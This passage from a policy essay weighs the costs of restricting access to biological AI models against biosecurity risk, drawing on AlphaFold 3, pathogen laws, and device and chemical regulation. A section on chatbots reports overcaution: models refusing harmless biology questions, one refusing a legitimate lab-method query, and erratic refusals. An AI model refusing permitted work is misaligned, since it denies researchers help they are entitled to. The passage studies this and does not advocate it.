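L has no obvious upper limit. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic could end civilisation can set L high enough to justify restricting a model that is almost certainly harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger with no weapon who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Many people conclude that decision-makers should ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities.

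Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who refuse all such bets have to accept other odd results, for example that a minute difference in probability can completely change which option is better. His argument concerns ideal choices with known probabilities. A regulator also faces the problem that nobody can check whether the chance of a catastrophe from one genome model is one in a million or one in a billion, and that difference changes L by a factor of a thousand.

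Righetti finds that most estimates of the average deaths in a major epidemic lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The most extreme epidemics therefore raise the average by a factor of about three or four, far less than the 200-fold disagreement about how likely an outbreak is. This comparison relies on the history of natural epidemics, so someone who expects engineered viruses to be much worse would not accept it.

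A small p, the chance that a model is high-risk, is also a more ordinary problem for a regulator than for a single developer, because a regulator oversees many models. If each of 1,000 models has a one in 1,000 chance of being high-risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. Governments routinely manage such risks, for example when they set standards for aircraft parts that rarely fail. The comparison works for p, which applies to many models, but it is poor for the chance that somebody uses a dangerous model to start a pandemic, which might never happen.

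Restricting a model can also cause large, unlikely losses, for instance by delaying a vaccine during the next natural pandemic. The chance that any particular model would make this difference is tiny, as is the chance that it would enable an attack. Anyone who multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous harm on one side has to do the same on the other, and the result then depends on which of two unmeasurable numbers is larger.

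## What restriction costs computational biology

The last section's $1 million figure for the cost of restricting a harmless model was invented. No access rule for biological models has been in force long enough for anyone to measure the real cost. The available evidence comes from related cases: a protein model that its developer held back, American controls on dangerous pathogens, and chatbots that refuse biology questions.

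A rule has a chilling effect on research when people give up work that the rule allows, because they are afraid of breaking it or can't tell where its limits are. Critics of access controls tend to use the term more broadly, for every loss. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress created new criminal penalties for mishandling dangerous pathogens, and a University of Connecticut graduate student faced prison for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent American bioscientists. A scientist who dropped a legal anthrax project after reading about the student would be an example of the chilling effect, but one who was refused a permit would not, because the rule itself stopped the work.

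Chilled work is hard to count, since nobody files an application and nobody receives a refusal. Whether through fear or directly, access controls on a biological model could cost science four things:

- work that nobody starts, as when a doctoral student picks another topic because she doubts she would get the model;
- work that starts late, while a developer checks an application;
- work that moves to another country, to a company or to a less restricted model;
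- the ability to check a model's claims and build on it, which researchers can lose even if they are allowed to use it.

### The model that other groups rebuilt

When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, outsiders could use the model only through Google DeepMind's server. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a protest letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, had more than 500 signatures when the developers promised to give academics the model within six months. They released it on 11 November, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). That day, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, that users had to submit a form and wait two or three days for the weights. Academics therefore went without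 the full model for six months, and the check then delayed them by a few days.

Biosecurity may have had little to do with DeepMind's decision to withhold AlphaFold3's code. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the biochemists' society ASBMB, says that *Nature*'s editor appeared to give biosecurity and ethics as reasons for leaving out the code, but that DeepMind never explicitly did. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was developing drugs with these methods. Whatever the motive, the episode is useful evidence of how withholding a model affects a field.

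Other groups started rebuilding AlphaFold 3. The reference list in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) dates the first papers on two comparable models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, to 2024, within eight months of the *Nature* paper. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released an open model called Protenix in January 2025, and a preview of OpenFold3 followed later that year. Matching AlphaFold 3 took longer. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that its February 2026 version of Protenix was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across varied tests with the same cut-off date for training data, a similar size and the same computing budget. That version came out 21 months after the *Nature* paper.

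*ConforNets* (2026) provides a more independent comparison. It used OpenFold3-preview and checked it against the AlphaFold 3 server on six sets of 30 to 42 test cases, many of them proteins that change shape. The open model scored roughly 8 to 13 percentage points higher on four sets, about the same on one and lower on one. The server's quota allowed only one AlphaFold 3 run, so the researchers couldn't calculate its margin of error, and they conclude only that the two models perform similarly.

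Some of the rebuilding was useful. Companies may use Protenix, for instance, whereas AlphaFold 3's weights are for non-commercial use. But two years after AlphaFold 3's academic release, some developers still can't compare their new models with it, even though it set the standard. *BioEmu2*, a November 2026 paper on a new protein model, left AlphaFold 3 out of its comparison "for licensing reasons". According to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Google DeepMind last changed the terms in November 2024.

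AlphaFold 3 is also unusual because thousands of scientists wanted it and several well-funded groups thought it worth copying. If the five-person genome group had to restrict a model that forty researchers elsewhere would have used, nobody would spend months building a substitute, and those researchers would go without. The total loss would be far smaller than with AlphaFold 3, but it would last as long as the restriction did.

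It is easier to estimate how often scientists build on each other's models. About a fifth of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's newer database, or roughly 240, are existing models that somebody trained further. Rivera points out that this kind of training changes the weights, so a user who has only an interface can't do it. Developers presumably made some of the 240 from their own models, which access controls would not have prevented. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how many would never have been made if every original had stayed on a server.

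### Twenty years of rules on dangerous pathogens

The United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that laboratories may hold only if they register. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules to 1995, when a man with white supremacist ties used a falsified letterhead to open an account with a supplier and then ordered plague bacteria by phone. The rules first covered only transfers between laboratories. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended them to anyone possessing a select agent and added background checks and security requirements. More than 400 facilities had registered by the end of 2012.

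*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares papers on anthrax and Ebola, which are select agents, from before and after 2002. It uses papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a control. It also compares the number of papers with the amount of American research funding.

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after | Fall |
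|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

If *Klebsiella* shows what would have happened to the others without the laws, the remaining fall is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules probably caused less than that. Funding for select agents rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and a laboratory with a new grant has to build and hire before it publishes. *Klebsiella* research had no such increase, so the control doesn't correct for this delay. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had co-chaired the committee behind the original rules, warns that the rules alone can't explain the fall. His objection is sound, though he had a stake in the question.

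Most of the other measures went the opposite way from what critics feared. Dias and colleagues found more papers, more authors and more newcomers after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. But more authors left the field than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*. Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. Joint work on anthrax shrank, but only in research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria, the research the rules should have affected least. A chilling effect in the strict sense would appear there, although foreign groups may have had other reasons to work without American partners.

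Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers took twice as long to do the same work and were paying for cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter a high-containment laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample, held in Germany, of the virus that killed an American soldier. The Army's own requirements caused some of these delays.

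A rule for biological models would not need guards or walls, so it is unlikely to make research five times as expensive. Background checks and foreign partners' reluctance to collaborate would carry over more easily from the select agent laws. Those laws also came with a great deal of new funding, without which the number of anthrax and Ebola researchers might have fallen. A rule for biological models may not come with similar funding.

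### Two pauses in risky virus research

In October 2014 the U.S. Government stopped new funding for projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals. It also asked everyone already doing such work to stop. Within days, scientists told a federal advisory committee that the pause had halted important public health research, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The pause lasted until December 2017.

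The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* called the pause's extent and impact unclear. The main funding agency had written to at least 14 institutions holding 18 grants or contracts. If those were most of the projects affected, the pause was too small to show up in a count of virology papers, even if it ruined several projects. Opponents of the pause worried particularly that students and postdoctoral researchers would move to other projects and not come back when it ended.

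A narrow rule can also affect research outside its stated scope. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that experiments that give a virus new abilities use the same procedures as experiments that take abilities away, and that studies often include both. Experiments that take abilities away, including those that weaken a virus, appear in more papers. CSET therefore expected any future regulation to affect both types. Biological models raise the same problem, since one model may predict both kinds of change.

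About half of the papers CSET identified, published between 2000 and mid-2022, had an American-affiliated author. An American funding rule would mostly not reach the groups that wrote the other half, so the work had plenty of places to go, though this doesn't show that any of it moved.

President Trump ordered a second pause in May 2025. Federal agencies were cancelling many research grants for other reasons at the same time, so anyone measuring the pause's effect will have to separate it from the effect of those cancellations.

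### Chatbots that refuse harmless questions

Chatbot developers have the most experience of restricting biology answers at scale, and outsiders can test the result. For the benchmark described earlier, Marshall and colleagues asked 52 chatbots from 10 developers each of 144 harmless questions ten times. Most of the chatbots answered more than 98% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, answering 76.3% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. Sonnet 4.6 was also the best at refusing the dangerous questions.

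The wrong refusals clustered near the boundary between harmless and dangerous biology. Marshall and colleagues had put many questions there on purpose, so a score of 76% doesn't mean a typical biologist would see a quarter of their questions refused. A plant geneticist might never see a refusal, while someone who studies influenza works near the boundary and would probably see more than average.

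The benchmark also leaves out part of what that person loses. It counts a chatbot's refusal to answer the 149 questions meant only for verified researchers as a success, but unless the company also runs a verification scheme, legitimate virologists lose those answers too.

Stricter refusals don't have to block more harmless questions. Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July 2026, and the share of questions it correctly refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless questions moved by no more than about two points. Claude Opus 4.8 was still far stricter, at 95%, and the most cautious models all made more mistakes on harmless questions. Tightening safeguards may therefore add few such mistakes at first, but many more as models become very strict.

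In September 2026 Constantinides and Quick, in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to research a method for removing human DNA from patient samples so that a laboratory can read the DNA of the microbes. It refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who works on the subject, scored the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's 75%. The test covered only one question, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

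Constantinides and Quick also say that Claude's safeguards are erratic. In one week, an Opus model refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Researchers can plan around a rule that always blocks the same topics, but unpredictable refusals have a chilling effect, leading people to avoid the tool even for work it would have allowed.

When a chatbot refuses a biologist's request, the biologist loses a few minutes, because another chatbot will answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best open models only about four months behind the closed ones. The refusal therefore does little to slow research, but it also gives little protection. Researchers who can't get a specialised biological model may have no alternative, so the chatbot evidence probably understates how much a refusal would hold up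 their work.

### What controls have not stopped

Offering a model only through a server can widen its use, because running a downloaded model takes suitable hardware and some command-line skill, and many laboratory biologists have neither. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* describes the AlphaFold 3 server as giving a wider group of users access to the model. But a developer can run a server and also publish the weights, so the wider use only counts in favour of restriction if developers would not otherwise have built a server.

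Human genomics is the best example of a field that works under access controls. Rivera describes the All of Us programme, in which the US National Institutes of Health link volunteers' genomes to their medical histories. The public can see summary data. To see more detailed data, researchers must take training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct, and their institution must sign a contract. Researchers apply once and then only describe each new project, an arrangement Rivera calls a passport. The programme also provides computing power for the analysis.

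Genomics has grown enormously under controls of this kind, but nobody knows how much more scientists would have done with open data. Human genetics also had a strong reason to accept the controls, because volunteers might not have given their genomes without a promise of privacy. That reason doesn't apply to models trained on public sequences.

The programme is also a poor guide to what a small group could offer, because a federal agency runs its checks and pays for its computers. If every university group with an unassessed model ran its own checks, a researcher who wanted to compare twelve models would have to fill in twelve forms and meet twelve definitions of a legitimate user. A shared passport that every group accepted would remove most of that work. Delay is probably the loss that a government can most easily reduce. At three days each, one after another, twelve applications take 36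 days.

### Who loses most

Checks on users rely on signs of professional standing, such as an institutional email address, a list of publications or a colleague who will take a phone call. A professor at a famous university can provide these more easily than a student at a new one. Rivera doubts that developers are equipped to decide which applicants to trust, and thinks that letting them decide may make access to scientific tools more unequal. A developer with no time to investigate an unfamiliar university will probably find it easier to say no.

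The early signatories of the AlphaFold 3 letter give a rough idea of who would face such checks. They include researchers in Ghana, Egypt, Brazil, India and Iran. More than a dozen gave their affiliation only as "Self". Some of those probably had employers and preferred to sign as individuals, but others may have been between jobs or working alone, and would fail even the lightest check in the NTI scheme.

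Controls on data would have a similar effect. Rivera points out that well-funded groups could get around them by producing their own measurements or using privileged access. Poorer laboratories depend on what others publish.

Poorer laboratories don't always do better with open weights, though. A group without a good graphics processor benefits much more from a free server than from downloaded weights, even if the server allows only ten predictions a day. For such a group, the second level of the NTI scheme, which opens the interface to everyone, could be better than full release, provided someone pays for the interface. The third level would be worse than either, because it requires credentials even to use the interface.

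Small companies can usually prove who they are, but a developer's licence may exclude them anyway, as AlphaFold 3's does. A government that wrote a rule purely for biosecurity would have no reason to exclude them. If the government left the terms to developers, some would probably use the rule as a pretext for commercial restrictions.

### How to measure the loss

Academics gained access to AlphaFold 3's weights in November 2024, but companies did not. A study could count how often papers from each group tested AlphaFold 3 or built on it, before and after that date. If academic use jumped and company use stayed flat, the difference would be an estimate of how much the weights helped researchers who already had the server. The estimate would be low, because open substitutes were appearing at the same time.

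A regulator about to introduce starting tiers could run a better test. It would randomly choose half of the models it planned to leave open and restrict them lightly for six months. Randomising in this direction is safe because the regulator can lift a restriction at any time. It could then compare how many outside groups used each model, how long they took to start, and how many new models they built from it.

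The trial would need to be large. Most models attract a few users and a handful attract thousands, so with 25 models in each group, the result would depend on which group happened to get the popular ones. Several hundred models would be enough to detect a large effect, and Epoch AI's database grows by more than 500 models a year.

These counts would still leave out work that nobody starts. Developers could record how many people open an application for access and abandon it, and ask them what they did instead. Reaching people who never opened one would require a survey of computational biologists that asks about particular models and includes universities that rarely appear on developers' lists of users.

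## How other regulators place untested products and organisms

Regulators of medical devices, chemicals and genetically engineered organisms have also had to decide where to place things that nobody had examined. They chose different rules, and some have dealt with the results for fifty years. The most important part of each rule is what happens when nobody acts, since nobody is likely to act on a small group's biological model for most of the time it exists.

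### New medical devices start in the highest class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class I devices, such as bandages, follow general rules, such as those on labelling. Class II devices must also meet requirements specific to their type. Class III covers high-risk devices, such as heart valves, which need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Since Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1976, a device of a new kind has gone into class III automatically, "regardless of its risk profile" (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation*, 2012).

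The exception is a device that FDA finds substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Its maker files a 510(k) notification comparing it with the older device, called the predicate. Devices that were on sale before 1976 stayed on sale and became the first predicates. Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024) report in *Beyond the 510(k)* that about 99% of the more than 155,000 devices FDA has let onto the market since 1976 came through 510(k) notifications.

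Automatic class III therefore gave makers a strong reason to present new devices as old ones. FDA has cleared a digital cough detector by comparing it with a medical magnetic tape recorder. Dangerous devices can be cleared the same way. In 2010 DePuy, an implant maker, recalled its ASR metal hips, which surgeons had put into about 93,000 patients worldwide. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the American version, which FDA cleared without a clinical trial, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each comparison in such a chain can look reasonable even when the last device is very different from the first. A scheme that let developers escape restriction by pointing to a similar public model would run the same risk.

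### A way out that took 36 years to work

In 1997, Congress created De Novo classification, a less demanding way out of class III. The maker asks FDA to put the device in class I or II and supplies performance data. If FDA agrees, later makers can cite the device as a predicate and use the cheaper 510(k).

At first a maker could not request De Novo classification directly. It had to file a 510(k), have it rejected, and then make the request within 30 days, as FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries* explains. Aboy and colleagues found no more than ten cases a year until 2012, when Congress dropped this condition, and more than 20 in every year from 2013 to 2022. The total had reached 374 by August 2023. Neither the starting class nor the standard of proof had changed. The growth of medical software probably explains some of the increase, but the old procedure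 also seems to have kept many low-risk devices in class III or pushed their makers to file a 510(k) with a strained claim of equivalence.

FDA publishes what happened to the requests it received in each fiscal year, which starts in October. These figures run to the end of June 2026.

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Granted | Declined | Withdrawn or deleted | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
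| 2023 | 96 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 270 |
| 2024 | 78 | 29 | 18 | 25 | 248 |
| 2025 (12 pending) | 68 | 28 | 7 | 15 | 278 |

The remaining requests never got past an initial check that the file was complete. A declined or withdrawn request doesn't show that the device was dangerous, because FDA can decline for lack of information. The device then stays in class III, where it began.

FDA granted 27 requests in calendar year 2025, compared with 3,238 510(k)s and 41 premarket approvals, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. The agency granted another 14 in the first half of 2026, when the average wait rose by just over 8%, according to an analyst's study of FDA data reported by MedTech Dive (2026).

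A regulator can meet its review goal while applicants wait far longer. The law gives FDA 120 days to review a De Novo request. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025 sets a looser goal of deciding 70% of requests within 150 days, counting only the days when FDA has the file. The agency met the 150-day limit for 71 of the 72 requests it accepted from fiscal 2024. Applicants still waited 248 days on average, because the count excluded the time companies spent answering questions, about half of the total. In earlier years, the average ranged from 164 days for requests received in 2008 to 651 days for those received in 2009. If restrictions on biological models lapsed after 180 days, developers would need to know whether the count included time spent answering the assessor's questions.

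The maker pays for the studies and, since October 2017, for the review. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the current review fee, effective 1 October 2026, as $191,020, or $47,755 for a qualifying small business. The standard fee is about 10% higher than a year earlier. The fee is $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for a premarket approval.

When FDA wrote detailed rules for the De Novo route for new devices, a commenter asked for a shorter procedure and a lower fee for devices likely to end up in class I, the lowest-risk class. FDA rejected the idea in *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) because it could not complete a proper review in the 15 days proposed and Congress had set the fees.

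If a scheme flagged one in ten biological models, assessors would face 50 or more a year. A useful comparison is FDA, which received 68 to 96 De Novo requests a year and has long experience, standard forms and income from fees.

### What the strict start did to new devices

The nearest evidence on the effects of automatic class III comes from established types of device that FDA later moved to a lighter class, since no study can compare American device makers with identical ones who never faced automatic class III. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares these types with ones that FDA had not moved. The lighter rules led to more and better inventions, especially from small and inexperienced firms, and severe injuries and other serious events did not increase.

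Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, summarised an earlier version of the results in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. For device types that moved from class III to class II, inventors filed about 15 more patents a year, from a base of 8, and companies introduced 2.3 more devices a year, from a base of 0.5. About 30% of the new devices came from companies new to the field. Fiedler described the evidence on harm as mixed and somewhat noisy.

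These effects are large, but FDA chose which types to move, and it presumably chose ones that years of use had shown to be fairly safe. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about the drawbacks of keeping a well-understood product in a strict class, but much less about the danger of starting a new one in a light class.

Some of the delay comes from companies not knowing what to submit. Ariel Stern found that the first company with a new type of device takes 34% longer to get approved than later ones, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. When FDA published guidance on what it wanted to see, approval times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months for four types of device, including heart valves and stents. FDA could write that guidance because it knew roughly what a safe heart valve does, but nobody can yet write the equivalent for a genome model.

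The first applicant also pays for evidence that helps its competitors. Apple ran a study of 602 people at five sites to support its app that reads heart rhythms from a watch. Samsung and Fitbit later used the cheaper route with Apple's app as the predicate, though they still had to do clinical testing, which FDA now requires for this kind of app. Aboy and colleagues point out that a first applicant can make entry harder for others by arguing for demanding tests. A company with a large private dataset could do the same if it were the first to have a biological model assessed.

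### American chemicals and the meaning of silence

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it made a new chemical. If EPA took no action in that period, which it could extend to 180 days, the company could go ahead without testing the chemical. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data.

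EPA staff made up for the missing data by comparing each new molecule with known ones. GAO found that they had taken some action to reduce risk on about 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or 11%, so not everything got through despite the permissive start. But the agency had to gather the evidence for acting itself, mostly at public expense, because the law capped the company's fee at $2,500.

Older chemicals got even less scrutiny. About 62,000 were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed there. Before EPA could order tests on one, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which it could seldom do without the tests, or that people or the environment were heavily exposed to it. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

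PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon, was one of these older chemicals. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about the chemical's risks, some of it dating from 1981. A community health study that DuPont paid for under a separate settlement later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney cancer. Defenders of a restrictive start would expect a company to know more than its regulator, as DuPont did for two decades. The law required companies to report evidence of substantial risk, but it relied on them to do so.

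Before 2016, a company could manufacture a new chemical if EPA did not act in time. Since Congress changed the law that year, EPA has had to reach a decision on every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If the agency lacks the information to judge, it has to impose restrictions or demand tests. If it misses the 90-day deadline, it must normally refund the fee, but the company still has to wait. The amendment changed the default for unassessed chemicals much more than it changed the burden of proof, because EPA still does most of the work of reaching a decision.

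The delays began immediately and have continued. By early 2017 EPA had a backlog of several hundred notices. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, and it attributed the missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning. In 2024 EPA raised the fee for a notice from $16,000 to $37,000, with a discount of more than 80% for small businesses. When a regulator restricts new chemicals by default and has too few reviewers, it delays harmless chemicals as well as harmful ones.

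Companies that make a new chemical in small amounts can apply to EPA for an exemption with a much shorter review. A rule that took effect in January 2025 closed this exemption to new PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. A new chemical's starting position therefore depends partly on whether it is a PFAS, which EPA can tell from its molecular structure, much as a developer can look up whether a model trained on pathogen data. A company could avoid the exclusion only by making a different molecule.

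The 2016 law also required EPA to evaluate older chemicals, starting with the ones it considers most important. The agency had to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, and each should take about three years. About 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States.

### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union's earlier rules exempted about 100,000 substances that were on the market by 1981, but companies had to test new ones if they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year. In a 2001 policy paper, the European Commission reported that the old, largely untested substances made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market. The system also discouraged companies from inventing replacements, because a new substance needed tests that its older competitor did not.

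The REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, applies the same rule to old and new substances. One of its articles is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register old substances, with the earliest deadline for the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances.

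Companies that sell the same substance must register it together and share existing animal tests. They must divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and each pays only for the data that its own volume requires. If they cannot agree, they pay equal shares. This avoids much of the problem that Aboy and colleagues describe with devices, where the first applicant bears a cost that later applicants avoid.

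Registration is easier to pass than the slogan suggests. ECHA checks that the file is complete but does not certify that the substance is safe, and the company can start selling if ECHA raises no objection within three weeks. Authorities who want to restrict a registered substance still have to make a case. The European rule therefore requires companies to produce data but sets a low standard for entering the market.

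By the last deadline, in 2018, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances. The Commission had expected about 30,000 substances. Some companies probably stopped selling minor substances to avoid the cost of registering them, which would be a loss if the substances were harmless. The original estimate may also have been too high.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment examined the files for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year and reported in 2015 that more than half failed at least one of the requirements it checked. ECHA originally had to check only 5% of files in detail, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. Requiring documents doesn't ensure that they are adequate, so someone has to check them. If biological models could leave a restrictive tier on a developer's declaration, the scheme would need similar spot checks from the beginning.

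### Genetic engineering, strict first and looser later

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. After a meeting at Asilomar in 1975, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that were binding on scientists with NIH funding and voluntary for companies.

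The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins. They assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed building, and often required bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. The level depended partly on how closely related the DNA's source was to humans, because scientists feared that human or monkey DNA might contain hidden viruses that infect people. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA required one of the two highest levels. NIH had no evidence that any of this was dangerous, so it used the DNA's source as a stand-in for risk.

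NIH then paid for experiments to test the fear, and its own scientists ran the best-known one. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They reported in *Science* in 1979 that the mice did not catch the virus. British scientists had already swallowed ordinary laboratory *E. coli* and found that it died out within days. Specialists at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that nobody was likely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ by accident.

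NIH began relaxing the guidelines in January 1979, and in the early 1980s it let most cloning in laboratory *E. coli* proceed at the lowest containment level. The mouse experiment tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium, and it addressed accidents, not deliberate attempts to make something dangerous. But a single publicly funded project helped free thousands of experiments from stricter rules, and no individual scientist had to prove that their own was safe.

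The strict early rules did hinder research while they lasted. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), the journalist Stephen Hall recounts the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its work to a high-containment laboratory in England in 1978 and came home to find that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company, won the race by building the human gene chemically, because the guidelines did not restrict synthetic DNA in the same way. Their method avoided the restrictions and also removed the feared hazard, since a gene built from chemicals contains no hidden viruses.

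The current NIH guidelines sort disease-causing organisms into four risk groups and list examples of the three riskiest. An unlisted organism is "not automatically or implicitly classified" in the lowest-risk group. A scientist who wants to work with it must assess its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed organisms. A committee at the scientist's institution reviews the assessment, and the institution pays the cost.

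The rule requires someone to assess the organism before work starts, and it gives them something to compare it with. It doesn't presume that the organism is dangerous, either. The university group with an unassessed genome model could assess it in much the same way if the Global Risk Index published its ratings by name.

### Harmless things held back and hazards left untested

| Regime | Where an unassessed item starts | Who produces the evidence | Who pays | If nobody acts |
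|---|---|---|---|---|
| US devices of a new kind | Highest class | Maker | Maker | Stays off the market |
| US new chemicals, 1976–2016 | 90-day wait | Mostly EPA | Mostly taxpayers | Company may sell |
| US new chemicals since 2016 | Waits for a decision | EPA, which can require company tests | Taxpayers and company | Stays off the market |
| EU chemicals, one tonne a year or more | Off the market until registered | Companies | Companies, sharing costs | Company may sell three weeks after filing a complete registration |
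| Cloning under the 1976 guidelines | Containment level set by visible features | NIH and other scientists | Mostly taxpayers | Stays under containment |
| Organisms missing from today's NIH lists | No group until someone assesses them | Scientist | Institution | Work waits |

Harmless products stayed under default restrictions wherever the process for lifting them was slow or missing. New medical devices had this problem for decades, and new chemicals in the United States have had it since 2016. Regulators usually know how many applications are waiting, but they can't count the makers who never apply, so official figures understate how many harmless products are held back.

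Most of the untested hazards were in products already on sale when the rules began. American and European lawmakers exempted old chemicals, and the FDA judged new devices by comparing them with old ones. These policies were cheap and popular, but they also protected old products from safer competitors. Europe corrected this by setting deadlines for old chemicals, starting with the largest volumes and some of the worst hazards. A scheme for biological models could set similar deadlines for assessing those already public, starting with the ones RAND rated Red.

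NIH's record looks best on both counts, since it loosened its guidelines within three years and no epidemic followed. This was partly luck, because the feared hazard turned out to be remote. If the mice had fallen ill, the guidelines would have stayed strict and angered many more scientists. NIH also had an advantage over FDA and EPA because most of the work used one well-known bacterium, so a few experiments could settle the status of a whole field. Biological AI models vary more, though many are adaptations of a few popular ones.

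### Where the comparison with software fails

DePuy could stop selling its hip implants and write to the surgeons who had used them. Chemicals are sometimes more like open weights because they are hard to recall once released. The United States stopped most production of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, in the late 1970s, and they are still in rivers and fish. But making more of a banned chemical takes a factory, while anyone can copy a model's weights perfectly at almost no cost. Inspectors can also stop a chemical shipment at a port, but a download from a foreign website doesn't pass through a port.

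The rules for devices and chemicals have exemptions for research. A company can make small amounts of a new chemical for research in the United States without the 90-day notice, and Europe requires no registration below one tonne. FDA lets doctors test unapproved devices in supervised trials. These exemptions work because laboratory use is separate from sale to the public. University groups, however, often share a biological model with other researchers by putting it online for everyone, so a research exemption would cover most of the field. Without one, restricting models from the start would affect more ordinary science than the rules for devices or chemicals do.

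Device makers and chemical companies can recover the cost of tests and fees from sales. The genome group gives its model away, so it would never recover even the small-business De Novo fee. Europe's sharing rule would help only when several groups had released nearly the same model, because they would need something in common to test.

Reviewers of devices and chemicals also have an easier question to answer. They ask what a product does to people when others use it roughly as expected, and they have decades of standard tests. An assessor of a biological model has to ask what a determined person could do with it, including after training it further on other data. A chemical does not gain new properties after registration, but users gave the first Evo model abilities that its developers had tried to leave out.

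The mouse experiments come closest to answering this kind of question. Rowe and Martin added a virus to the bacteria, rather than testing them as found, to see whether the worst plausible version was dangerous. An assessor could do the same with a widely used biological model by training a copy on pathogen data on a secure computer and measuring what it learned to do. A reassuring result would be some evidence about every adaptation of that model, at least until someone found better data. A worrying result would come too late to withdraw a model that was already public, so the best time to run the test would be before its developers released the weights.

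## What an assessment takes and who pays for it

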